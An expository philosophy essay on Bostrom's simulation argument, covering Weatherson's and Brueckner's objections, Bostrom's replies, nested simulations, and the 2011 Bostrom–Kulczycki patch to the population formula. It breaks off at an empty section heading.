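# Brueckner's objection to the simulation argument and the Bostrom–Kulczycki patch

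## Bostrom's argument of 2003 and Weatherson's attack on its indifference principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* in 2003. It uses probabilistic reasoning to conclude that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations survive to reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilizations run many detailed simulations of their own past, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in such a simulation.

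Brian Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, attacked the principle that Bostrom's argument uses to move from statistics about people in general to a belief about oneself. Anthony Brueckner published a short objection of a different kind in 2008, and Bostrom (2009) answered it in *The Simulation Argument*. Then Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, reported an error in the mathematics of the original paper and offered two repairs. This patch repairs a different fault from the one Brueckner alleged, though readers often take it for the answer to him. According to Bostrom and Kulczycki, nobody had noticed the fault before.

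### The trilemma

Bostrom starts by assuming that consciousness does not depend on what it runs on, so a computer that carried out the right processes in enough detail would have experiences, just as a brain does. Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects instead that felt experience needs specifically biological processes, such as electrical oscillations in neurons. Chalmers (2024) discusses and rejects this view in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*. Someone who shares Godfrey-Smith's suspicion would reject Bostrom's argument at this first step.

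Bostrom then estimated that 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations would be enough to simulate the whole mental history of humankind, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Such a computer could simulate all of that history using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. An *ancestor simulation* is a simulation that a mature civilization runs of its own history, detailed enough for the people in it to be conscious. A civilization with the technology to run such simulations has reached the *posthuman stage*. Weatherson calls a conscious simulated person a *Sim*.

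After that it is a matter of counting. Suppose that H people, on average, live in a civilization before it reaches the posthuman stage. Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations that get there, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilizations with an interest in running ancestor simulations, and N_I the average number of simulations that these interested civilizations run. Each simulation contains H Sims, because it covers the same history. So for every H people at ground level (the world that is not itself a simulation) there are f_P·f_I·N_I·H Sims. Divide the Sims by everybody, cancel H, and the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who are Sims comes out as

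f_sim = f_P·f_I·N_I / (f_P·f_I·N_I + 1)

(This is the formula that contained the error of 2011.) Say that one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, that one in ten of those takes an interest, and that each interested civilization runs a million simulations. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and f_sim is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. Pessimism about survival and about interest hardly dents the result, since N_I can be so large. To bring f_sim down to one in a hundred with the same N_I, the product of f_P and f_I would have to fall to about one in a hundred million. Hence the trilemma, Bostrom's claim that at least one of these propositions is true:

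1. Almost no civilizations become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run many ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experience are Sims.

The philosopher David Chalmers points out two simplifications in the counting in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his book on virtual worlds. People in the distant past may not have had experiences much like ours, and many simulations would cover only a region or a period. He estimates that these points change the figures by only a couple of orders of magnitude, which matters little if N_I is large enough. More seriously, the formula leaves out people with human-type experiences who are neither Sims nor early humans. Posthumans might re-enact their history with living organisms on a terraformed planet, or build robots with minds like ours. If such beings outnumbered the Sims, all three propositions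 could be false. Chalmers thinks considerations about physical resources make this unlikely, but he counts ruling it out as a substantive assumption.

### From a fraction to a credence

None of this yet concerns what you or I should believe about ourselves. For that Bostrom needs a bridge, and he calls it the *bland indifference principle*. Write Cr for credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and SIM for the hypothesis that I am a Sim. Then, if I have no other relevant evidence,

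Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Supposing that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are Sims, my credence that I am one should be x.

Bostrom supports this with an analogy from genetics, which Jonathan Birch later took up in an objection of his own. In the analogy, x per cent of the population carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA. The sequence has no visible effects, and nobody knows of any correlation between it and anything a person could observe without a gene test. If you haven't had the test, your credence that you carry the sequence should be x per cent. This holds even though carriers and non-carriers have different minds and memories, because everyone's mind differs from everyone else's, and the differences have no known link to the sequence. Bostrom thinks the same reasoning applies to being a Sim, provided we know of nothing that would make simulated experience differ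 from the original kind.

Because the minds in the analogy differ, it supports a principle of indifference that covers people with quite different lives, as long as the differences carry no information about who is simulated. A principle limited to people whose experiences are exactly alike would be easier to defend, but it would be of little use here, because perhaps nobody else in the universe has exactly my experiences.

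Given the indifference principle, the trilemma constrains what one may believe. Someone whose credence in "(1) or (2)" is 0.7 has 0.3 left for the case in which civilizations become posthuman and run many ancestor simulations. In that case f_sim is close to 1, so by the principle they must assign nearly all of the 0.3 to SIM. If Sims are rare in the other cases, those cases add almost nothing, and the person's credence in SIM should be about 0.3. They can lower it only by becoming more confident that civilizations die out or abstain from running such simulations.

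Bostrom's argument therefore yields a constraint, not the conclusion that we are Sims. People often attribute to him a further inference, here called the *classic argument*, that we are probably Sims because Sims greatly outnumber non-simulated people. He does not endorse it, because he does not claim to know that (1) and (2) are false. According to Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom in 2005 put the probability that we are simulated on the order of 20 per cent. Birch likewise states a conditional conclusion, that we should give SIM significant credence unless we are confident that posthuman civilizations are extremely rare or extremely rarely interested in running simulations.

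Bostrom has not always distinguished the two. The abstract of his 2003 paper gives the third option as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", and Chalmers shows that this does not strictly follow. Suppose that most people are in fact Sims, but that I have decent grounds for my credence of 0.7 in "(1) or (2)". Then (1) and (2) are both false, yet my credence in SIM should be 0.3. It does follow that I should be highly confident in the disjunction "either (1) or (2) is true, or I am a Sim". Stating the third option as a claim about the fraction of people who are Sims, as above, avoids the problem.

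### Weatherson's four readings

Weatherson does not dispute the assumptions about technology or the counting. He thinks that Sims will probably come to outnumber humans by a wide margin, which is more than Bostrom accepts, as Bostrom remarks on his website *The Simulation Argument*. Weatherson is therefore worried by the classic argument, and he attacks the indifference principle, which both that argument and Bostrom's need.

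Weatherson supposes that the bland indifference principle must be justified as an instance of a more general principle that, for *any* property, my credence that I have it, given that a fraction x of human-like beings have it, should be x. He tests this general principle on an imagined agent called Rat, who is much like you or me except that she is perfectly rational.

The indifference principle is plainly false if it is read as a rule about Rat's present beliefs and applied to every property. Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be rightly confident that she does. Bostrom agrees with this.

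One might restrict the rule to properties that Rat does not know whether she has. Weatherson gives a counterexample to this version. Last night Rat was in her rocking chair, listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens, watching baseball, drinking vodka and thinking about Bostrom, when she stubbed her toe. Call anyone who has had an experience almost exactly like that a C. Rat knows that she is a C and that hardly anybody else is. Now define a *suman* as a human who is a C or a Sim who is not. Since almost nobody is a C, the Sims and the sumans are nearly the same people, so if more than 90 per cent of people are Sims, more than 85 per cent are sumans. Since Rat cannot tell whether she is human or a Sim, being a suman is an open question for her too, and the rule applies to both properties. It then requires a credence above 0.9 that she is a Sim and above 0.85 that she is a suman, so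 her credence that she is both must be at least 0.75. But anyone who is both is not a C. Rat would therefore need a credence of at least 0.75 that she is not a C, although she knows that she is one.

The obvious response is that Rat does know something relevant to being a suman, namely that if she is one, she is one of the human ones. The principle could then exclude any property for which Rat knows that, if she has it, she also has a narrower one. This correctly excludes sumans, but it also excludes Sims, because Rat knows that if she is a Sim, she is a Sim who is a C, and therefore a him. The restricted principle may be true, but it no longer implies the instance that Bostrom needs.

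Weatherson thinks that any purely formal repair will fail in this way, for a reason that goes back to Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. Goodman's invented predicate "grue" applies, roughly, to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", and we cannot tell the good predicate from the bad one by logical form. Likewise, one can define "suman" from "human" and C, but one can equally start with "suman" and "him" and define a human as a suman who is a C or a him who is not, so any reason to favour the ordinary pair has to come from outside logic.

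On the remaining reading, the general principle governs Rat's *prior* credences, the ones she would have before taking any of her evidence into account. Weatherson finds this version fairly reasonable. But to derive what Rat should believe now, Bostrom also needs the premise that all of Rat's evidence is probabilistically independent of whether she is a Sim. Weatherson gives three reasons to doubt this premise.

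Weatherson starts with what evidence is. If it consists of more than conscious experience, a human and a Sim may have different evidence even though everything seems the same to both. According to externalists about evidence such as Timothy Williamson, part of a person's evidence is the thing she perceives, so seeing a dagger and hallucinating one provide different evidence. W. V. O. Quine's view that evidence consists in the irritation of our sense organs has a similar consequence. A Sim has no eyes, at best sim-eyes, so if Rat's evidence includes the irritation of her eyes, that evidence entails that she is human.

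Then there is a point about probability. Each item of evidence may be independent of a hypothesis while the items together are not. (Toss two fair coins: neither result alone bears on whether the coins match, but the two together settle it.)

Finally, Weatherson suspects a fallacy. We have no reason to think that Rat's evidence is likelier for a human than for a Sim, but that does not give us a reason to think it equally likely for both, which is what the premise needs. If the lack of a reason were enough, the same argument would show that the evidence is independent of being a suman, and it cannot be independent of both. Calling "human" a natural property and "suman" a contrived one does not help. Weatherson takes Goodman's riddle to show that our credences about natural properties should be especially *responsive* to evidence, but Bostrom's premise makes the natural hypothesis the one that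 no evidence affects.

Weatherson concludes only that Rat breaks no rule of rationality if she is confident that she is human while knowing that most human-like beings are Sims. He does not claim that she must believe she is human.

### What a human can see

In a 2004 blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, Weatherson picked out the point he thought most important. He argued that because he knows he is not feeling cold, he is not equally likely to be each of the conscious beings that exist. At most, he should be indifferent among beings whose experiences he cannot tell from his own. He is very likely the only such being, and since he is material, the proportion of such beings who are material is 1.

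This is the narrow indifference that the DNA analogy was meant to replace, and I doubt that the calculation helps Weatherson. If only one being has exactly his experiences, the fraction of Sims among such beings is either 0 or 1, and the question is which. He gets 0 by assuming that he is material. Without that assumption, we have to use an expected fraction. Chalmers argues that this expected fraction is the same for people exactly like me as for people broadly like me, unless some feature of my experience is evidence for or against my being simulated.

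In the comments under the post, Weatherson acknowledged that assuming he was material would beg the question if he were trying to convince a sceptic. But he was resisting an argument that claims to start from our ordinary beliefs, and he saw no reason to give up one of those beliefs until someone showed it to be false. He also thought he did not need to assume he was material, because he could simply *see* that he was.

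The natural objection is that a Sim would think so too. Weatherson replies that being unable to tell two situations apart need not work in both directions. Someone who has drunk four martinis cannot tell their abilities from the ones they had after two. But their judgement was better after two, so they may still have been able to tell then that they were safe on a steep flight of steps. In the same way, a Sim may be unable to tell that it is not material, while a material person can tell that they are, because their perception puts them in touch with real tables and beer mugs.

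This seems right as a point of logic, but Bostrom's reply depends on cases where a statistic is added to the example. In such a case, you feel fine after two martinis, and someone reliable tells you that nine out of ten people who feel exactly as you do have had four. You may well be able to manage the steps, but it is less clear whether you may still be confident that you can.

### Bostrom's reply of 2005

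Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, first replied that he had never held the general principle. The bland indifference principle concerns only one property, being a Sim, and it rests on cases like the DNA sequence, in which a person has no information about which group they belong to. This answers the spaghetti westerns objection, and it means Bostrom does not need a formal rule for sorting properties.

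It does not fully solve the problem of the sumans. Suppose there are 900 Sims and 100 humans, and one in a hundred of each group is a C. There are then nine Sims and one human among the Cs. A person who learns that she is a C should keep her credence of 0.9 that she is a Sim and lower her credence that she is a suman from about 0.9 to 0.1. This is the result Bostrom wants, but it depends on the stipulation that stubbed toes are equally common in both groups. Surveys could establish this kind of fact for the DNA sequence, but nobody has surveyed any Sims. There is a substitute for surveys that Weatherson does not consider. An ancestor simulation reruns a civilization's history, and if it does so faithfully, toes get stubbed in it about as often as they did the first time. For ancestor simulations, at least, this looks like a positive reason for independence and not merely the lack of a reason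 against it.

Bostrom's second point is that the principle fixes a credence before one counts any other evidence. Someone who has further evidence about whether they are simulated should then use it. This clarifies the principle and makes it compatible with much of what Weatherson believes about evidence, but it leaves open whether a human has evidence that a Sim lacks.

On Quine's version of that claim, the evidence is the irritation of one's eyes. Bostrom could draw on *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, where Chalmers (2003) holds that the words of someone who has always lived in a simulation refer to things in that simulation. When such a person thinks "I have hair", "hair" refers to virtual hair, which they have, so the thought is true. By the same reasoning, a Sim's word "eyeballs" refers to whatever Sims have in that place, and "my eyeballs are being irritated" is as true for the Sim as for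 the human. Nobody can find out which of the two they are by reciting the sentence. An externalist could reply that the sentence expresses different facts when the human and the Sim say it, and that those facts are the evidence. So the point about reference blocks an easy argument for "I am human" but doesn't refute the theory behind it.

Bostrom argues against the theory itself that one cannot trust appearances where illusions are ubiquitous, even if one's own happen to be accurate. He also distinguishes his argument from the brain-in-a-vat puzzle. A sceptic who raises that puzzle asks us to rule out a bare possibility, and an externalist can fairly decline. The simulation argument starts from what we believe about the world and its technology, and gives a conditional reason to think that simulated experience is common. Weatherson's defence in the comments, that he may keep his ordinary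 beliefs until someone gives him a reason to drop them, is weaker against an argument that offers such a reason.

Chalmers has since developed the point through a series of cases. In one, a reliable authority tells you that half of all people, chosen at random, have just received a drug that makes them hallucinate a normal-looking environment. You seem to see a cat, and it is real, because you did not receive the drug. Chalmers thinks you should be only 50 per cent confident that the cat is real. An externalist could suggest that the real cat is part of your evidence and entitles you to be sure of it, but he thinks this is clearly wrong. In another case, nine out of ten zebras in zoos are holograms, or all of them are in nine out of ten countries. If you know this, you should be 90 per cent confident that the zebra in front of you is a hologram, even if it is real. The simulation case has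 the same structure, with worlds in place of countries and tables in place of zebras. Chalmers adds that most externalists can accept these verdicts because they already allow that other evidence can defeat the evidence of perception.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) argues against a related principle of Adam Elga's, on which people in the same world with indistinguishable experiences should treat all their possible positions as equally likely. He concedes that it would beg the question to cite Williamson's theory, without argument, against someone who rejects it. The theory only reduces the number of people who might accept such principles. His main objections to Elga come from cases with infinitely many duplicates, where indifference leads to probabilities that seem contradictory. These objections apply to Bostrom's argument only if the number of people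 is infinite, and then f_sim is undefined anyway unless one replaces it with some limiting proportion.

To resist the zebra cases, an externalist has to deny that the statistics defeat the evidence of one's eyes. Chalmers knows of one who comes close, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. She holds that a person looking at a real zebra may still know that it is a zebra despite the news about holograms, but that the belief is unreasonable. Applied to simulations, her view implies that a human who knows that 90 per cent of people like them are Sims may still know that they are human, but is unreasonable to believe it. Her view therefore does not support Weatherson's claim that the belief is rational.

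## Brueckner's objection of 2008 and Bostrom's reply of 2009

Weatherson granted that Sims will probably outnumber humans but disputed what this implies about whether one is a Sim. Anthony Brueckner instead questioned the claim about numbers. His three-page article in *Analysis*, *The Simulation Argument again* (2008), cites only Bostrom's 2003 paper and Weatherson's response to it. This section's account of the article relies on the passages Bostrom quotes in his reply, *The Simulation Argument*, and on a footnote in Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* (2024).

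These sources record two objections from Brueckner. One is that Sims cannot build computers and so cannot create further Sims. The other is that nobody can say how probable it is that Sims greatly outnumber non-simulated people (the claim called *high ratio*). Brueckner directed both at the classic argument because he took Bostrom to be arguing that we should believe we are Sims.

### Can a Sim build a computer?

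The first objection can be set out in four steps:

1. One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting Sims to outnumber humans is that Sims will build computers and run ancestor simulations of their own.
2. A Sim cannot really build a computer. It merely seems to the Sim, inside the simulation, that it has built one.
3. A new Sim needs a real computer to run on.
4. So Sims cannot create Sims, and simulations inside simulations add nobody to the count.

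Brueckner supports this with the old example of a brain in a vat, which a scientist keeps alive and feeds with false sensations. The brain may seem to itself to put another brain in a vat, but no second brain comes into existence. Brueckner thinks a Sim is in the same position, and he says it is a confusion to think that "stacked virtual machines" could produce more and more Sims.

Bostrom replied in the same journal in 2009, and he began by addressing Brueckner's misreading. He defends only the trilemma and the conditional claim that if almost all people like us are Sims, we should think that we are too. He thinks we are probably not Sims. He therefore doesn't need a reason to believe that Sims outnumber humans.

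Bostrom then pointed out that Brueckner had misquoted him as saying that Sims "will run" their own ancestor simulations, when he had written in 2003 that they "may then run" them. The misquotation matters because it turns a speculation about the argument's consequences into one of its premises. In the original passage, Bostrom was discussing what we should conclude if we ever ran ancestor simulations ourselves. That would be strong evidence against the first two propositions, so we would have to conclude that we are Sims and suspect that our simulators are Sims too. Bostrom went on to give a reason for doubting that simulations nest in this way.

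Bostrom next points out that the computers at ground level have to do all the work, including the work of any simulations that Sims run. A ground-level civilization with enough spare computing power for 1,000 simulated histories can run all 1,000 itself if no Sims run simulations. If the Sims in each history run nine more, each first-level simulation takes ten times as much computing power, so the civilization can run only 100 of them. Each now contains ten histories, so the total is still 1,000. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) adds that each level must have strictly less computing power than the level that runs it. If the simulators save computing power by simulating physical detail only where the inhabitants look, the simulation will also slow down considerably once the inhabitants start computing heavily themselves.

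This point is weaker if computing power is not what limits the civilization. Bostrom's 2003 estimates imply that a simulation needs very little of the computing power available. If one history takes 10³⁶ operations, his upper figure, and the people in each history run a million more, then a first-level simulation with one level nested inside it takes about 10⁴² operations, which his planet-sized computer could perform in one second. A second nested level raises the total to 10⁴⁸ operations, or eleven and a half days, and a third to 10⁵⁴, or more than 30,000 years. A civilization might support the first nested level or two without running any fewer simulations of its own, and the number of Sims would then rise enormously. But Bostrom says only that the effect of nesting on the total number of Sims is unclear, and that seems right.

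Bostrom's last point is that when one computer runs inside another, the computation really takes place at every level. A *virtual machine* is a program that behaves like a computer, so that other programs can run on it. Bostrom's example is a Java applet, a small program that runs on a virtual machine inside an ordinary computer. An applet could itself be a virtual machine that runs a second applet, and so on. Someone who could watch the electrons in the circuits would find all of these computations there. If the innermost applet multiplies two long numbers, it gets the right product. By contrast, someone who dreams of using a calculator has no reason to trust the figure on its display, because nothing has done the multiplication.

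The same goes for what a Sim does. A Sim who lifts her left arm causes a different pattern of computation in the ground-level computer than if she had lifted her right. If she writes and runs a program, the ground-level computer carries it out. If that program is an ancestor simulation, its Sims exist physically in the same hardware as she does. Bostrom thinks a form of computationalism (the view that the right computation is enough for a mind) would be odd if it implied that brains and emulations of brains can be conscious but emulations of emulations cannot.

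### Where the objection fails

Bostrom is right if consciousness does not depend on what it runs on. *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* assumes this *substrate-independence*, and Bostrom says that Brueckner does not challenge the assumption.

Brueckner first concludes that a Sim cannot create a mind that runs on a real computer *that the Sim really builds*. One can grant this, since a Sim adds no chips to the ground-level machine, but it does not follow that the Sim cannot create a mind. For that, Brueckner needs the third step above, whose natural reading is that a new mind needs new hardware. Substrate-independence contradicts this reading, because the new mind needs a new computation, which existing hardware can perform.

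Brueckner's claim that Sims cannot create Sims is true of some simulations. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, observes that simulators could create the appearance of powerful computers by simulating a single observer's experiences, without any virtual machines. A Sim in such a world who seems to have built a computer has built nothing, much like the brain in the vat. Whether Sims can create Sims therefore depends on how much of their world the simulators compute. Brueckner's claim was about Sims in general, and it is false for any simulation detailed enough to contain working computers.

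Even if it were true of all Sims, the trilemma would still hold. Bostrom's formula needs only the simulations that ground-level civilizations run, and in the earlier example these alone brought f_sim to 0.9999.

In *Are We Sims?*, Beisbart (2014) raises a more serious challenge, which concerns the premise that Brueckner did not dispute. Beisbart accepts substrate-independence for the sake of argument but denies that a computer simulating a brain must have the right structure. The computer passes through states that match the successive states of the brain, but its parts do not interact as the parts of a brain do. The value for one neuron may be stored in different places in memory at different times, and what a register holds next depends partly on the stored program, which corresponds to nothing in the brain. Beisbart concludes that the resemblance is too weak to make consciousness likely.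 If so, there may be no Sims even at the first level, and the simulation argument fails.

Beisbart restricts this to all-purpose computers. He allows that special hardware, with components connected as neurons are, might resemble a brain closely enough. Someone could therefore hold the combination of views Bostrom finds odd: that brains and emulations on brain-like hardware are conscious, but an emulation running on a virtual machine inside another emulation is not, because no physical parts are arranged in the right way for it. Brueckner's conclusion about stacked machines would then be correct. But this position makes consciousness depend on the layout of the hardware as well as on the computation, so it departs from the computationalism that Bostrom assumes and Brueckner does not challenge.

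### Harris on levels of simulation

Nested simulations matter more in later work than in Bostrom's original argument. Harris numbers the levels, with ground level as 0, the simulations run there as 1, the simulations run inside those as 2, and so on. If Sims are as able and willing to run simulations as their makers were, each level should have many times more people than the one before. So if we are Sims, we have no reason to think we are at an especially low level.

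Resources at ground level are finite, however, so the levels must stop somewhere. Harris adopts the philosopher Preston Greene's idea that a civilization risks termination by running an ancestor simulation. If the civilization consists of Sims, its simulation might overload the computers at ground level, or the inhabitants of that simulation might start another that does. The simulators might also foresee an overload and shut everything down first. A civilization that cannot tell whether it is at ground level therefore has reason, for its own survival, not to run ancestor simulations, and Harris infers that the second proposition of the trilemma is probably true.

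Harris sets Brueckner's objection aside in a footnote, saying that for this purpose it does not matter whether Sims create simulations or merely simulate creating them. That is correct for the argument about risk, since the computing load could be just as heavy if the inner simulations contained nobody. It is less clearly correct for the claim about levels, which compares numbers of conscious beings. If Brueckner were right, there would be no conscious beings beyond level 1, and any Sim would know which level it was on.

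Bostrom comments on Harris's argument on his website, *The Simulation Argument*. He notes that almost every civilization would have to avoid running simulations. If a tiny fraction of them cared more about running simulations than about the risk, or if a few of their members ran some against the interests of the rest, most people like us could still be Sims. By his formula, if only one civilization in ten million runs ancestor simulations but each of those runs a billion, there are 100 Sims for every non-simulated person. Nearly everyone would therefore have to act on Harris's reason for caution. Harris concedes that human behaviour over climate change and nuclear weapons might suggest otherwise, but attributes much of that behaviour to ignorance and the difficulty of collective action.

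### The probability of high ratio

Brueckner's other objection is known from one sentence in Thomas, who reports that Brueckner considers the probability of high ratio *inscrutable*. A probability is inscrutable if we have no basis for giving it any value. This differs from considering high ratio improbable or giving it a probability of one half, as one would for a fair coin. The classic argument needs high ratio to be likely, so it cannot proceed if nobody can say how likely high ratio is.

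Thomas distinguishes this from the more elaborate charge, made by Birch and others, that the classic argument undermines its own evidence. That charge doesn't appear in the passages Bostrom quotes either, and Birch's references include Bostrom's reply but not Brueckner's article.

Bostrom's reply does not discuss inscrutability, but his opening point weakens that objection. One can accept both the trilemma and the conditional claim without assigning a probability to any of the three propositions. By 2008 Bostrom had already written on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, that we "currently lack grounds" for eliminating any of the three, which partly agrees with Brueckner's view.

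But Bostrom also says that we are probably not Sims, which is a judgement of probability. By his own indifference principle, his credence that he is a Sim should be at least roughly as high as his credence in high ratio, so he can think it improbable that he is a Sim only if he also thinks high ratio improbable. Thomas puts Bostrom's credence in high ratio at roughly one third, a figure that has no basis if the probability is inscrutable.

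One possible basis is a second kind of indifference. Harris says that proponents of the simulation argument recommend roughly equal probabilities for the three alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. The bland indifference principle does not support this, because it applies only once the fraction of Sims is given, whereas this recommendation divides probability among hypotheses about what the world is like. Someone can fully accept the DNA analogy and still ask why ignorance about the fate of civilizations should give each alternative a probability of one third.

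The formula gives Brueckner some support here. Whether high ratio holds depends on the fraction of civilizations that run simulations multiplied by the average number each one runs. We have seen no civilization reach the posthuman stage, so both quantities are very uncertain. If the fraction could be anything from one in ten to one in a trillion, and the number anything from a thousand to a trillion, then the ratio of Sims to non-simulated people could be anything from one in a billion to a hundred billion to one. Arguments like Harris's may lower the fraction, but it is hard to say by how many powers of ten. The patch of 2011 fixes a different fault and does not estimate either quantity. Thomas's later argument avoids the problem because it does not use high ratio as a premise.

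Inscrutability is also a problem for people who are sure they are not Sims. Suppose the evidence shows only that the probability of high ratio is between 0.05 and 0.9. If Sims are rare whenever high ratio is false, the indifference principle gives almost the same range for the probability that I am a Sim. To be confident that I am human, I would need to know that the true probability is near the bottom of that range, and on Brueckner's view nobody knows that. To stay confident, I would have to reject the indifference principle, as Weatherson does, or find some evidence that I am human.

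## The error in the formula and the two repairs of 2011

Bostrom and Kulczycki reported a mathematical mistake in the formula for f_sim that had "so far passed unnoticed". Neither Weatherson nor Brueckner had questioned the formula itself. Bostrom and Kulczycki mention Brueckner only in a note that lists him with other commentators, including Weatherson and Chalmers, and they do not discuss whether Sims can create Sims. Thomas cites their paper as a correction to the 2003 argument.

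### Where the formula goes wrong

The 2003 formula contains no population figure, because H cancels. But in the derivation, H stood for both the average number of people who live in a civilization before the posthuman stage and the number of Sims in one ancestor simulation. The average covers all civilizations, including those that die out, whereas a simulation repeats the history of a civilization that survived to run it. So H cancels only if the civilizations that run simulations have the same average pre-posthuman population as the others.

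Bostrom and Kulczycki illustrate the problem with a universe of two civilizations. One contains 1,000 billion people and dies out. The other contains 10 billion people, becomes posthuman and runs 100 simulations of its history. Half of all civilizations then become posthuman, all of those run simulations, and each runs 100, so the product in the formula is 50 and f_sim is 50/51, or about 98 per cent. But there are 100 × 10 billion = 1,000 billion Sims and 1,010 billion people at ground level, so the true fraction is 1,000/2,010, or about 50 per cent. The formula in effect puts 505 billion people, the average of the two civilizations, into each simulation, when each holds only 10 billion.

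They then describe a more extreme case, in which all three propositions of the trilemma seem to be false. One enormous civilization never becomes posthuman, while many smaller ones do and run simulations. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 99 small civilizations of 10 billion people, each of which runs 1,000 simulations, and that the enormous one contains 100,000 trillion people. Then 99 per cent of civilizations become posthuman, so (1) is false. All of these run simulations, so (2) is false. The Sims number 990 trillion, less than a hundredth of the enormous civilization's population, so about 99 per cent of all people are not Sims and (3) is false. The formula would have put f_sim at 99.9 per cent.

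A universe could be like this if some civilizations mature quickly while others last a very long time without maturing or dying out. Ancestor simulations cover only the pre-posthuman phase, so a civilization that matures early has a short history to simulate.

### The first repair: a limit on the difference in population

A posthuman civilization could run an enormous number of simulations, so the trilemma can still hold when the difference in population is large, provided the difference is not enormous too. Bostrom and Kulczycki prove a version of this in an appendix, assuming that only finitely many people ever live.

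Choose a large number N, and call a civilization *simulating* if it runs at least N ancestor simulations. Suppose there are s simulating civilizations, with an average of H_s people in their pre-posthuman phases, and n other civilizations, with an average of H_n. The others include civilizations that never mature, civilizations that mature and run no simulations, and civilizations that run fewer than N. The added assumption is

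H_n/H_s ≤ N/1,000,000

There are s·H_s + n·H_n people at ground level. There are at least N·s·H_s Sims, because each simulating civilization repeats its own history at least N times. Therefore

f_sim ≥ N·s·H_s / (N·s·H_s + s·H_s + n·H_n)

Dividing top and bottom by N·s·H_s gives

f_sim ≥ 1 / (1 + 1/N + (n/s)·(H_n/H_s)/N)

By the assumption, (H_n/H_s)/N is at most one millionth, so

f_sim ≥ 1 / (1 + 1/N + (n/s)/1,000,000)

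If f_sim is above 99 per cent, (3) holds and there is nothing left to prove. Suppose instead that it is 99 per cent or less. Then the denominator must be at least 100/99, which means that

1/N + (n/s)/1,000,000 ≥ 1/99

If N is at least 9,900, the term 1/N is at most 1/9,900. Since 1/99 − 1/9,900 = 1/100, the other term must be at least 1/100. So n/s is at least 10,000, which means there are at least 10,000 other civilizations for every simulating one.

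The last step is to show that this makes (1) or (2) true. Let a be the number of civilizations that never become posthuman, and b the number that do but run fewer than N simulations, so that a + b = n. If b is at least 99s, at most one posthuman civilization in a hundred is a simulating one, and (2) holds. If b is less than 99s, a must be greater than 10,000s − 99s = 9,901s. Counting the s simulating civilizations, fewer than 100s civilizations then become posthuman, so at least 99 per cent of all civilizations never do, and (1) holds.

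To support the assumption, Bostrom and Kulczycki consider the case where the difference is at most a factor of one million. About 100 billion people have lived on Earth so far. If simulating civilizations rarely have far fewer than that, non-simulating civilizations would need to average more than 100 million billion people to exceed this limit. A steady world population of 20 billion would take five million generations, or about 100 million years, to reach that total. They think this is ample time for a species like ours to either die out or develop posthuman technology.

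This is persuasive about a typical civilization, but H_n is an average, and a few very large civilizations could raise it. If one non-simulating civilization in a thousand had 100 billion billion people, that would break the limit, however small the rest were. It is hard to see how a species could become so numerous without ever learning to build good computers, though nobody has a sample of civilizations to check.

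### The second repair: our place in history

The other repair relies on what we know about when we live and makes no assumption about total populations. A civilization that lasts for 100 million years without maturing contains a vast number of people, but hardly any of them live, as we do, within a few decades of the first fast computer processors. So even if most people across all periods are at ground level, most people in our position might be Sims.

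To make this precise, Bostrom and Kulczycki use a *centred proposition*, a claim about who, where or when one is, such as "I was born in the computer age". Call it E, and call anyone of whom it is true an E-observer. The repair works if we know some E about ourselves that meets three conditions:

- (i) A substantial fraction of the pre-posthuman histories that lead to many ancestor simulations contain an E-observer.
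- (ii) Among the histories that contain any E-observers, those that do not lead to many simulations do not contain vastly more of them, on average, than those that do.
- (iii) We have no other information that enables us to tell that we are not Sims.

Their example is a person's *computer age birth rank*, which depends on how close the person's birth is to the moment when their civilization builds its first processor with a clock speed of at least 1 MHz. On Earth, that moment was a little under forty years before they wrote. The person born closest to it has rank 1, the next closest has rank 2, and so on. Let E be "My computer age birth rank is 1 billion". Any civilization that goes on to run ancestor simulations has presumably built such a processor and had a billion births, so condition (i) holds. At most one person in any history can have a given rank, so condition (ii) also holds, however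 many people the history contains.

In the universe of two civilizations, there are 100 simulated histories and two unsimulated ones. If the civilization that died out got as far as the processor, each of the 102 histories contains one person of rank 1 billion, and 100 of those people are Sims. The fraction of Sims at that rank is therefore 50/51, the same as the faulty formula gave. Counting one person per history makes every population equal to 1, so H cancels legitimately. The true fraction for people in general is still 50 per cent, but someone who knows their rank should use the fraction for people of that rank, because it takes account of more of what they know.

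A more specific fact about oneself could defeat this reasoning if there were grounds for thinking that most people who share it are not Sims. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example in which we have reason to think that every civilization that ever runs ancestor simulations starts within a year of its first 1 MHz processor, and shuts down any simulation whose inhabitants have not started running their own within a few years of their first such processor. We have had these processors for decades and still cannot run ancestor simulations, so our continued existence would be evidence that we are not Sims. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no actual grounds of this kind.

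Bostrom and Kulczycki also mention a third possible repair, based on the doomsday argument. They decline to use it because they do not want their conclusion to depend on whether that argument is sound. According to the doomsday argument, we should doubt that vastly more people will live after us, because that would make our position in the sequence of births extraordinarily early. The result depends on the *reference class*, the group of people among whom one treats oneself as a typical member. If the class includes everyone, including posthumans, the argument supports proposition (1). If posthumans are excluded, the argument suggests that histories with vastly more pre-posthuman people than ours has had so far are rare, which is close to what the first repair assumes.

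In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues also propose what they call a new patch, but it is unrelated to the population error. They argue that aliens might simulate us even if our descendants never do, so either we live in a simulation, or civilizations and processes that create simulations are absent or extremely rare in the whole universe.

### Wehr's corrections

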